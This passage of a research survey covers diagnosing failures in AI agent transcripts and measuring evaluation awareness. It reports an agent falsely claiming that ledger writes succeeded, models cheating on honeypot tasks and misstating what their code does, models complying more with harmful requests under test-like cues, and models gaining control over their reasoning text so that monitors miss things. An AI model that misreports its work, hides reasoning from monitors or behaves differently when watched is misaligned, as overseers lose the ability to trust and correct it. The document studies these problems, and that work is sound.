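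An average of 3.2 more violations followed the first error, so the part of a transcript with the most errors may be a poor place to look for the cause. In one task, the agent had to deposit a $25 cheque before closing a customer's account. It left the amount out of the deposit command, so the money never arrived and the agent could not close the account. It kept repeating the faulty command and, when it tried to diagnose the failure, attributed it to the account information.

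These distances count only required steps, so the gap in the full transcript may be much longer. The earliest error also counts as the root cause only by definition. Without restarting the run from points before and after that error, an investigator cannot tell whether the run was already likely to fail before it or could still have recovered afterwards.

### Automated diagnosis

Several research groups have built programs to find the faulty step in long transcripts. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents one called AgentScope. It converts a transcript into a graph of reasoning steps and actions, then has a language model answer narrow questions about parts of the graph, such as whether a tool call fits the purpose stated in the previous step. The questions cover ten types of failure, including loops and stopping too early. AgentScope then selects the problem that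 best explains the bad result.

The table shows how often three methods found the exact step that the test's designers had marked as the cause. All three used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without access to the correct solution to the task. The figures in brackets also count answers within three steps of the marked step as correct.

| Method | 303 transcripts with inserted failures | 126 from agent systems designed by an algorithm | 58 from agent systems designed by hand |
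|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole transcript at once | 3.3% (18.8%) | 21.4% (78.6%) | 3.4% (29.3%) |
| Model reads it step by step | 1.3% (13.2%) | 25.4% (69.0%) | 24.1% (44.8%) |
| AgentScope | 31.4% (54.1%) | 25.4% (65.9%) | 22.4% (29.3%) |

AgentScope has a large lead only on the first set, which Bi and colleagues made by inserting failures into successful runs. They inserted the same ten types that AgentScope looks for, which may explain part of the lead. AgentScope named the type of failure correctly in 46 per cent of these transcripts, compared with 18 per cent for a single reading by GPT-5.1. On the other two sets, which come from earlier research, it was no better at finding the exact step than a model reading step by step. The bracketed figures are less impressive for short transcripts, because a three-step margin accepts up to seven answers.

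Some of the apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as the cause. The earlier research generally marked the first mistake, whereas AgentScope selects the one with the greatest effect on the result. In the ledger run, the first mistake is the claim at step 15, but skipping the comparison at step 22 was arguably decisive because the comparison would have revealed the missing entries. Resampling can help decide between the two steps because it measures how much each one raised the chance of failure.

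Another program, AgentRx, described by Huo and colleagues, has a language model write rules that a correct run should satisfy and check every step against them. A second model then uses the list of violations to find the faulty step. A rule for the ledger agent might be to reread the ledger after any failed write. The supplier could check this rule in transcripts from all its customers and find other runs in which the agent skipped the step, even when the entries happened to be complete. Automated diagnosis is not yet accurate enough to establish the cause, but it can suggest where to start resampling.

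### How far to trust the reasoning text

At step 15, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the entries went through. It might have taken the same actions if it had written that some were missing but the bookkeeper wouldn't notice, but the wholesaler would then have a different problem. Reasoning text can help to distinguish a mistake from a deliberate false report. In tests described in the GPT-6 Astra system card, monitors (language models that look for misbehaviour) did substantially better when they could read the reasoning as well as the actions.

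A model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. These figures may understate how reliable the written reasoning is. Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that omitted the hint counted as faithful on other measures.

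A model could also disguise its reasoning if it had enough control over what it wrote. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes CoT-Control, a test of this ability ("CoT" is short for "chain of thought", or reasoning text). Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a test question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. OpenAI tested 13 models in early 2026, and no frontier model among them followed the instruction in more than 15.4 per cent of its reasoning texts. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the research paper on CoT-Control, gives the example of reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of this kind only 5 per cent of the time.

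OpenAI considered these low scores reassuring, because a model that cannot keep a word out of its reasoning may also be unable to hide a plan there. But following an odd instruction is only a stand-in for hiding misbehaviour, and the scores soon rose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning text and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Longer texts are harder to control, so OpenAI compared texts of similar length. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent.

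OpenAI adds that its concerns about evasion come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. For someone investigating an ordinary failure, missing reasoning may be a bigger problem than disguised reasoning. Even when it was under no pressure to hide its reasoning, Astra wrote less of it and more often wrote almost none, which explains most of the decline. The gap between the two models largely closed when their reasoning was equally long, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, the testers introduced a change that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified those answers in its reasoning on grounds that appeared unrelated to the change.

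Astra can also solve harder problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing any reasoning. AISI estimated that Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve half of those that take a person 3.6 minutes. The estimate for Astra may be too high if its training data included some of the problems.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that reasoning text will become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Different training may help. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker and Anwar describe rewarding models for reasoning text that carries information about their eventual output. This helped monitors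 predict unsafe responses, and the training involved no monitor that the models could learn to fool.

Reasoning text can also mislead the reader. Exame describes an AISI simulation in which one OpenAI model checked another's transcripts for violations. The checker missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of transcripts or explain the difference. Until someone explains it, investigators would be wise to judge the actions before reading the reasoning.

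To test whether the agent's claim at step 15 matters, the investigator can replace it with "The write may be incomplete" and restart the run, say, 200 times. If failures fall from 142 to six, the claim was affecting what the agent did next. If they stay near 142, something earlier had already made failure likely, and the claim was only a by-product.

### What activation probes add

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that looks for a distinction in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. To build one for the ledger agent, the investigator would collect activations from runs in which a write failed and runs in which it succeeded, then fit a weight for each activation. If a is the list of activations at one token, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probe's score is

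s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·a + b)))

A score near 1 indicates a failed write. If the score at step 15 is high but the text describes the write as successful, the model may have made a false statement despite retaining the information about the failure. A low score would suggest that it had lost that information.

Probes do not depend on what the model writes, so they can be useful when the reasoning text is missing. According to Business Today, OpenAI uses them as the first layer of its monitoring. Other models then review the reasoning and tool calls, and agents can investigate the full transcript.

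A probe can, however, learn the wrong distinction. If every failed write in its training examples came with the word "timeout", the probe may detect only that word. Even a correct reading does not prove that the information affected the agent's behaviour. The investigator can test this by steering the relevant activations and checking whether the failure rate changes. A firm that rents a commercial model normally can't probe or steer it.

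False alarms also add up over a long run. If a probe wrongly flags 1 per cent of steps and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in 26 per cent of good 30-step runs, or about 52 of the wholesaler's 199 good nights. The probe is more informative if the investigator has already chosen a few steps to examine.

### When instruments change the run

Instrumentation can disturb a run even if the agent does not recognise it, for example by adding delays. If the ledger connection closes after 30 seconds and logging adds half a second to each write, a write that used to take 29.8 seconds will now fail. Delayed requests may also join different batches on the server, which affects rounding.

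A debugging program can also change the result by adding text that the agent reads, such as a note appended to a tool's output or a log file left in a folder, because this text alters the probabilities of all later tokens. AgentTether avoids this while recording by intercepting calls between the agent's software and the model. Zhao and colleagues say this leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, although any extra processing can still affect timing. AgentTether can also intervene by adding corrections to tool results or inserting messages that appear to come from the user, but Zhao and colleagues warn that intervening too often can disrupt the task.

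Other instruments change how a tool behaves. For example, logging software may retry a failed call before passing an error to the agent. In the ledger job, these retries would remove some of the timeouts that lead to false reports, and the fault would seem to have disappeared.

Runs without the added instruments serve as a control. The wholesaler could toss a coin each night to decide whether to switch on the extra recording, then compare the ledger with the orders for both groups of nights. But each group would need about 4,700 nights to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in the failure rate from 0.5 to 1 per cent. Restarts are quicker. The agent fails 12 per cent of the time after a timeout, so about 350 restarts with the instruments and 350 without would give the same chance of detecting a fall to 6 per cent.

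These restarts cannot show whether the instruments change the number of timeouts, so the wholesaler should separately compare timeouts, run length and the number of tool calls with and without the instruments. If the failure rate changes, the agent may also have recognised the recording, but establishing that requires a different experiment.

### From a located step to an explained cause

The restarts show that the run became likely to fail at step 15, but not why the agent wrote that the entries had gone through. The error message may have left it unclear whether the write was complete. The instructions may have warned the agent never to enter an order twice, which could have discouraged it from trying again. Or its training may have rewarded reports of success.

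The investigator can test the first two explanations by changing the error message or removing the warning, then restarting the run from the timeout. If either change lowers the 12 per cent failure rate, that supports the corresponding explanation. Testing the effect of training requires comparing the model with one trained differently, since every restart uses the same model.

A successful repair does not prove that the diagnosis was correct, because an intermittent failure may disappear on its own. With AgentTether's diagnosis and guidance, Qwen3.7-max completed 49 of the 83 banking tasks it had initially failed. Retrying without a diagnosis was enough for about 22 of them.

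A repair can fail even when the diagnosis is right, because the agent may stop following it. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents a diagnosis at the start of a new run, only 71 per cent were still following its instructions at step five, and about half at step 13.

An explanation is more convincing if it predicts failures in new situations. If an unclear error message causes the false claim, the agent should make similar claims after unclear errors from other tools, such as an email server. While the investigator tests this, the wholesaler can prevent further false reports by holding back the agent's message whenever the ledger's totals differ from the orders.

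## Measuring whether a system can tell a test from real use

An agent can deliberately behave better in tests only if it can tell them from real use. Researchers have therefore tried to measure this ability separately from its effects on behaviour. They ask models to classify transcripts as tests or real use, count how often models mention being tested, or look for the distinction in a model's internal activations.

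### Asking models to classify transcripts

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random test transcript above a random real-use one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. According to Li and colleagues, the highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' transcripts. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports a human baseline of about 0.92 overall.

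Li and colleagues' EvalDetectBench updates this method with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models each read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether its purpose was to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance. If vₖ is 1 when the answer to question k is "test" and 0 when it is "real use", the transcript's score over K questions is

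P(test) = (1/K) × Σ vₖ

Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues assembled 20 questions and chose a separate set for each model. They tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the combination with the highest AUROC. A combination chosen from so many will score better on the transcripts used to choose it than on others, so they also checked the method on other transcripts. It gave an AUROC of 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6. Needham and colleagues' questions worked about as well for GPT-5.4 but understated some other models' ability by up to 0.08.

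In the main study, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. These scores may be slightly too high because they cover all the transcripts, including the one-fifth that Li and colleagues used to choose the questions.

### How the source of a transcript affects the score

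A test transcript usually comes from the model under study, but a real-use transcript may come from any model. To see whether this matters, Li and colleagues had six models classify real coding conversations that the same six models had produced. Every conversation was real, so the scores should not have depended on which model wrote the replies, but that model's identity accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variance. Every judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and their scores were 0.155 lower on average than those of the other conversations. A tester who used only those conversations as examples of real use would therefore get a higher AUROC than one who used conversations with GPT-5.4.

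The models did not simply favour their own family's writing, since the average score was 0.498 within families and 0.521 across them. The users' requests did not explain the difference either. When Li and colleagues kept only the user's first message and had each judge write its own reply, the gap between sources shrank from about 0.15 to 0.10, and the requests from Claude's users now looked the most like tests. Claude's style of reply had evidently more than offset this in the original conversations. The effect remained when they replaced only the last one to nine messages of a conversation.

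The simplest remedy is to take real-use transcripts from models in the same family as the one under study. A developer may not have any before release, so Li and colleagues also propose a statistical correction. It puts the real-use scores from each source on a common scale, then mixes 10 per cent of the rescaled score with 90 per cent of the original. This raises AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, but part of the gain may come from breaking ties. Five yes-or-no questions allow only six scores, so many test and real-use transcripts tie at 1. The correction changes only the real-use scores, and lowering one from 1 to 0.99 puts it below every test transcript that scored 1. The range of 0.76 to 0.89 does not include this correction.

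### Objections to classification scores

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks transcripts, so a model can score well even if it often mistakes real use for a test. For example, a model that gives every real-use transcript a 0.8 probability of being a test, and every test transcript 0.9, has a perfect AUROC of 1 even though it rates every transcript as probably a test. Such over-reporting is common. In the experiment with six models, the judges answered "test" about half the time, although every conversation was real.

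Mentioning a test in the question may make the model more likely to classify a transcript as a test. If this raises all scores equally, AUROC does not change, which is why Li and colleagues chose it as their main measure. But the question may raise scores more for ambiguous real-use transcripts than for obvious tests, and AUROC would then be too low. Three of the 20 questions avoid mentioning tests, for example by asking whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone. These reduce the problem but still direct the model to features it might not otherwise have used.

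The answer also depends on what counts as a test. When asked about the origin of transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost always said they came from a benchmark. When asked about the motivation behind the same transcripts, it almost always said that someone wanted a practical task done. Both answers are reasonable, because a benchmark can consist of realistic work.

A model might also answer dishonestly to conceal its ability. If it gave the wrong answer every time, its AUROC would be 0, which would reveal the ability as clearly as a score of 1, but random answers would conceal it. Li and colleagues did not test for this, and they say earlier researchers had not either.

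They treat classification as an upper limit on what a model would recognise unprompted, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. The limit is not strict, because their work shows that badly chosen questions can understate a model's ability, and because an agent can investigate its surroundings during a task, for example by opening folders that a finished transcript never shows.

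Public transcripts are a weak substitute for a provider's actual traffic. People who publish their conversations may differ from other users. Some of the labels are also debatable. Twenty of the "real-use" transcripts in EvalDetectBench come from red-teaming at Anthropic, in which people try to make a model misbehave. A model that classified those as tests would arguably be right, but the benchmark would count each one as an error.

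### Counting what models say about tests

*Verbalised awareness* is evaluation awareness that a model states in its reasoning or output. The title of Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) quotes an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Counting such statements doesn't require asking the model anything extra, so it avoids the priming problem.

Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* (2025) reports how often the model showed signs of recognising tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In one test, the model takes a ten-question exam and learns from a document that its developers will remove some of its knowledge if it scores too well. A second language model searched the reasoning for signs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew the whole situation was a test, and quoted the relevant passages.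 It found such signs in up to 33 per cent of runs, depending on the version of the exam.

If a is the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, and s is the share of those runs in which it mentions this, then

share of runs with verbalised awareness = a × s

A count of 6 per cent could mean that the model recognises 6 per cent of tests and always mentions it, or that it recognises 60 per cent and mentions it in a tenth of those. The count is therefore a lower bound on a. Apollo Research also gave finished transcripts to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked for its best guess at why the interaction had taken place. When the test was for covert subversion, such as disabling a monitor, the model almost always answered that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend. It had mentioned being tested much less often during the runs. The question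 was open-ended and did not suggest a test, but small changes in the format of the transcript affected the answers.

Models that do not reason in writing before they answer have few opportunities to mention a test. Apollo Research found that such models verbalised awareness of being tested in at most 1 per cent of runs, but could not tell whether the models had failed to recognise the tests or had not mentioned them. Reasoning models can also leave out any mention of a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview to support the point that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

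A rising count is equally hard to interpret. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that verbalised awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. The model may have become better at recognising tests, more inclined to mention them, or both. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Anthropic and two outside evaluators found the model significantly better at recognising tests than its predecessors, which suggests that recognition did improve.

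False alarms can make the count too high. Apollo Research estimated from quick human checks that its grader wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the covert-subversion transcripts. The grader's instructions produced many false alarms on the exam, because a model that mentions the exam has not necessarily realised that the surrounding story is also a test. Apollo Research had to write separate instructions for the exam.

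Models may also mention being tested during real use, so a count of these mentions in tests needs a comparison with real use. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model called Beam mentioned being tested about as often in tests as in response to real prompts, except in a test of attempts to defeat its safeguards. A high count doesn't prove that a test result is wrong. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated awareness of being tested had only a limited effect on their behaviour.

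### Looking for the distinction in activations

A linear probe can look for evaluation awareness without asking the model anything. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama-3.3-70B. Their simplest one used pairs of texts in which a model answered "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it was undergoing an evaluation. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer gave a direction v. The score of a new prompt with T tokens is

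s = (1/T) × Σ aₜ · v

where aₜ is the list of activations at token t. A high score means that the activations point in the "test" direction.

On 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from real use, this probe had an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, and a classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of the model's 80 layers using the same 400 prompts, which inflates the score. But the best of 80 classifiers guessing at random would typically score only about 0.57, so this selection cannot explain a score above 0.8.

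Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four sets of prompts for studying deception. It classified all the prompts about insider trading as tests, 94 per cent of those about sandbagging, 81 per cent of those about role-playing and 37 per cent of those about lying. They suggest that the prompts about lying may look more natural because they are short and describe realistic situations.

Test prompts often look different from real ones, so a probe may detect format rather than purpose. Devbunova varied format and purpose separately in Llama-3.1-8B. She rewrote real users' requests as exam questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as tests that read like ordinary conversation. She trained one probe only on exam questions and ordinary user requests, and another on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

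| Prompt | Probe trained on two kinds | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Test in exam format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test in conversational format | 0% | 100% |
| Real request in exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Real request in conversational format | 0% | 0% |

The first probe had learned to recognise exams. Devbunova concludes that the second had learned the difference in context between tests and real use, but it may have learned only to recognise the subjects that users asked about, because both groups of real requests came from the same collection of user conversations. It also classified all 920 prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as real use, which would be surprising if it had learned what a test is.

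*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* applied the same design to models' own classifications. Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC fell from 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.491 when format no longer revealed the answer, and the best of 32 models reached only 0.622. Neutral rewording of another set of prompts also made 13 of 36 models significantly less accurate. Probes trained on the original prompts still scored at least 0.98 on the reworded ones. The activations therefore retained information that separated the two groups, but this could again be the prompts' subject, which rewording preserves.

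A probe's results may have little connection with what the model says. Heidari and colleagues built probes for six open-weight models from 16 pairs of phrases telling the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, every probe separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. But when each model answered 1,000 questions from the honesty test three times, at most 6.1 per cent of any model's answers contained even a weak or ambiguous sign of awareness of being tested, and at most 0.2 per cent contained a clear one.

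Prompts with more test-like activations did not reliably make models more likely to mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every layer of every model, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction. But when Heidari and colleagues steered models in the test direction, the models generally mentioned tests more often, so the direction can influence what a model says even though it predicts very little without steering.

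*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* compared all the methods across 37 models and found that the ability to classify chat transcripts did not correlate significantly with either the strength of the probe signal or success when the format gave no clue. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) likewise suggests treating evaluation awareness as a collection of partly related phenomena. A low score on one measure is therefore weak evidence that a model would score low on another.

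### Do larger models recognise tests better?

If awareness grew predictably with model size, developers could forecast it before training a larger model. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) used the method of Nguyen and colleagues on models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They report that the distance of AUROC from 0.5 follows a power law, meaning it rises by a constant factor each time a model's size doubles.

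The evidence for a scaling law is weak. Chaudhary and colleagues give no exponent, and only one model in their main analysis has 70 billion parameters. They count 15 models but name only ten outside Alibaba's Qwen family. They excluded the Qwen models because the results were anomalous and the training data might have included test data. The Qwen results did not rise with model size, so excluding them made the pattern look more regular.

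*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen and tested more sizes within each family. Manek also asked each model to classify the same 400 prompts directly. "Depth" is the position of the layer where the probe works best, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best probe AUROC | Depth | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
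|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
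| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

With 400 prompts, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.025, so the small differences may be noise. The fall from 0.756 to 0.586 in Gemma 2 is much too large to be noise, and it contradicts a general rise with model size. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the dataset. The models could not complete its questions from the first 60 per cent of the text, so simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

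He concludes that models generally represent the distinction better than they express it. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because AUROC measures ranking, while accuracy depends on the final answer. A model that answers "evaluation" to every prompt is right half the time, even if it assigns actual tests a much higher probability of being tests than it assigns the other prompts. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model also gave a usable answer to only 60 per cent of the prompts.

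Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, because probes work best in their earlier layers. Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model gives this little support. Its probe works best at the first of 48 layers, and Manek measured activations before each layer processed them. At that point the model has not yet combined information from different tokens, so the probe can depend only on which tokens the prompt contains.

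Training seems to matter more than size. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a tenfold increase in size raised the AUROC of models' own classifications by only about 0.07, while training to follow instructions raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. Heidari and colleagues found the same tendency in Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from several stages of training. Training on example answers made the probe more accurate and raised the share of answers showing some sign of awareness from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model.

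### Cues that give a test away

Nguyen and colleagues report that Needham and colleagues found that typical signs of a test include specialised testing terms, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal language. Other studies identify more signs, but most of these signs also occur in real use.

| Cue | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exam format | A question with four lettered options | Real users also ask mathematics questions that look like benchmark items |
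| Mention of grading | "We will also grade your final message" | Real work also has review criteria |
| Formal, impersonal requests | Instructions with no greeting or follow-up | Automated systems send such requests every day |
| A detail out of place | A fact about pizza toppings among unrelated documents | Real folders contain stray material |
| A convenient discovery | A memo revealing that the developers' goals conflict with the agent's | It may be an attempt to manipulate the agent |

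Models give different weight to the same cue. When a spreadsheet task in EvalDetectBench included a line about grading, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the line as decisive evidence of a test, but GPT-5.4 classified the task as practical work.

The wholesaler could look for cues in its own rehearsals by asking the ledger agent's model to classify 50 transcripts from rehearsals and 50 from working nights. Using its own transcripts avoids the problem of public ones, and using the same version of the model for both sets avoids differences in style. If the model were guessing, its AUROC would fall between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95 per cent of such comparisons. A score of 0.8 would show that some cue distinguishes the rehearsals, perhaps invented customer names, round totals or a ledger with only a week of entries. The wholesaler could change one of these at a time, run new rehearsals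 and see whether the score falls.

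## Experiments on whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Even if the ledger agent's model can distinguish rehearsals from working nights, the agent may do the same work on both. To learn whether recognition affects its behaviour, an investigator has to vary whether the agent classifies the situation as a rehearsal or a working night, keep everything else the same and see whether the failure rate changes.

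### Why a correlation does not settle it

Sorting existing rehearsals by whether the agent mentioned a test, then comparing its conduct in the two groups, can mislead because the same feature of a rehearsal can affect both recognition and conduct. Suppose the wholesaler plants one error in each rehearsal ledger to see whether the agent reports it. Half of the errors are crude, such as an order for minus 400 crates, and half are subtle. A crude error is easier to spot, but it also makes the rehearsal easier to recognise. The agent could therefore report more errors in the rehearsals where it mentions a test, even if recognising the test has no effect on its reporting.

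| Planted error | Rehearsals | Rehearsals in which the agent mentions a test | Share of errors reported, with or without such a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 100 | 80 | 95% |
| Subtle | 100 | 20 | 60% |

In the 100 rehearsals where the agent mentions a test, it reports the error 88 times (80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.60). In the other 100, it reports the error 67 times (20 × 0.95 + 80 × 0.60). The agent looks 21 percentage points more honest when it suspects a test, although in this example the suspicion has no effect on its behaviour.

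In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) gave three open-weight reasoning models harmful requests, such as drafting a post that spreads falsehoods about vaccines. A judge model then picked out passages of reasoning that did or did not show awareness of a test. For QwQ-32B, 16.4 per cent of the aware passages came from runs in which the model carried out the request, compared with 38.8 per cent of the unaware ones. Abdelnabi and Salem believe this gap arose because the requests that aroused no suspicion were less harmful, so it may not show that suspicion made the model behave better. When they artificially strengthened QwQ's awareness on another set of tasks, it complied with harmful requests more often.

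Comparing runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't can also hide a real effect. If the model recognises every test but says so in only half of them, it may behave the same way in both groups even if recognition strongly affects its behaviour.

Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI model puts another through many scenarios, do more than count remarks about being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the judge used those readings to connect awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The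 post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. The connection is also a judge's interpretation of a single run, and only a rerun without the awareness would show whether the choice depended on it.

Researchers have tried three ways of changing the awareness itself. Each can change something else at the same time.

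| Intervention | What the investigator changes | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Changing cues | Text that the model reads, such as a notice about a benchmark | How harmful the task seems, or what the model thinks the tester wants |
| Steering | Internal activations linked to recognising a test | Related ideas, and the model's general competence |
| Training in new beliefs | What the model has learned about whoever scores its work | How prominent the subject of the training documents becomes |

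### Changing the cues

The simplest experiment is to add a line telling the model that it is being tested. In the test by peralice described earlier, adding "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating by about four fifths but hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The task was a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut. Trying several changes would have cost too much, so peralice chose a line that announced the test plainly. Real tasks would hardly ever contain such a line, so the result may not carry over to the subtler clues that models normally have.

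The notice also told the model both that it was in a test and that the test was about behaviour. A model might stop cheating because of the second piece of information alone. To separate the two effects, a tester could compare this notice with one announcing a benchmark of running speed, which would reveal the test without hinting at what the graders were looking for.

Fable 5.2 seems to be an exception so far. A post published four days before this result reported that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test, and according to peralice, Fable 5.2 appears to be the first whose cheating depends on being told that it is in one. The small change in Fable 5.1 fits the earlier finding. A model can recognise a test and cheat anyway, perhaps because it doesn't treat the shortcut as forbidden or because it is aiming for a good score. Evaluation awareness may do little to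 distort the measured cheating rate of such a model.

Without the notice, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on average on an unfinished benchmark of honeypots, and almost never in most environments. The next most honest model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30 per cent. In the runs flagged for Fable 5.2, the numbers it said its solutions used differed slightly from those in its code. The difference mattered, although these runs had at first looked like mistakes by the grader. When peralice then gave it a task from the public benchmark TerminalBench 4.0 that had exploitable flaws but was not a honeypot, it cheated there too. Its low rate on the honeypots may therefore be partly due to recognising them, but one ordinary task is too little evidence to say how much.

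Cues that suggest a test can also make models behave worse. Abdelnabi and Salem wrote 150 pairs of harmful tasks that differed only in a name, such as forging an academic transcript for Stanford University or for "Test University". They counted a model as complying if it called the document tool and filled in the content, so they did not have to rely on a judge. The invented names raised compliance from 36 to 70 per cent for QwQ-32B, from 20 to 38 per cent for Qwen3-32B, and from 12 to 21 per cent for a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

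The models may have treated the invented names as a sign that their actions would have no consequences. In one run on a related task, Qwen3 wrote a fake endorsement from a real celebrity after reasoning that the example was hypothetical. But a forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist is less harmful than one from Stanford, so a model could reasonably treat the two requests differently without considering whether it was being tested.

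### Steering models towards and away from awareness

Steering leaves the prompt alone, so the task looks exactly as harmful as before. Abdelnabi and Salem first trained a linear probe to separate aware from unaware passages of reasoning, which it did with 93 to 95 per cent accuracy. They then looked for the 800 rows of the model's weights that pointed most nearly in the probe's "aware" direction, m, and changed each row w:

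w ← w + αm

A positive α strengthens awareness and a negative one weakens it. This method edits the model once, instead of adjusting its activations during each run, for the same purpose. On held-out prompts, QwQ's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 17.7 per cent of cases before editing, 57.9 per cent after an edit towards awareness and 0.8 per cent after an edit away from it.

The table shows how often each model then carried out the harmful tasks.

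| Model | Edit | Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | None | 36% | 70% |
| QwQ-32B | Towards awareness | 56% | 85% |
| QwQ-32B | Away from awareness | 29% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 20% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | Towards awareness | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | Away from awareness | 42% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 12% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Towards awareness | 28% | 40% |
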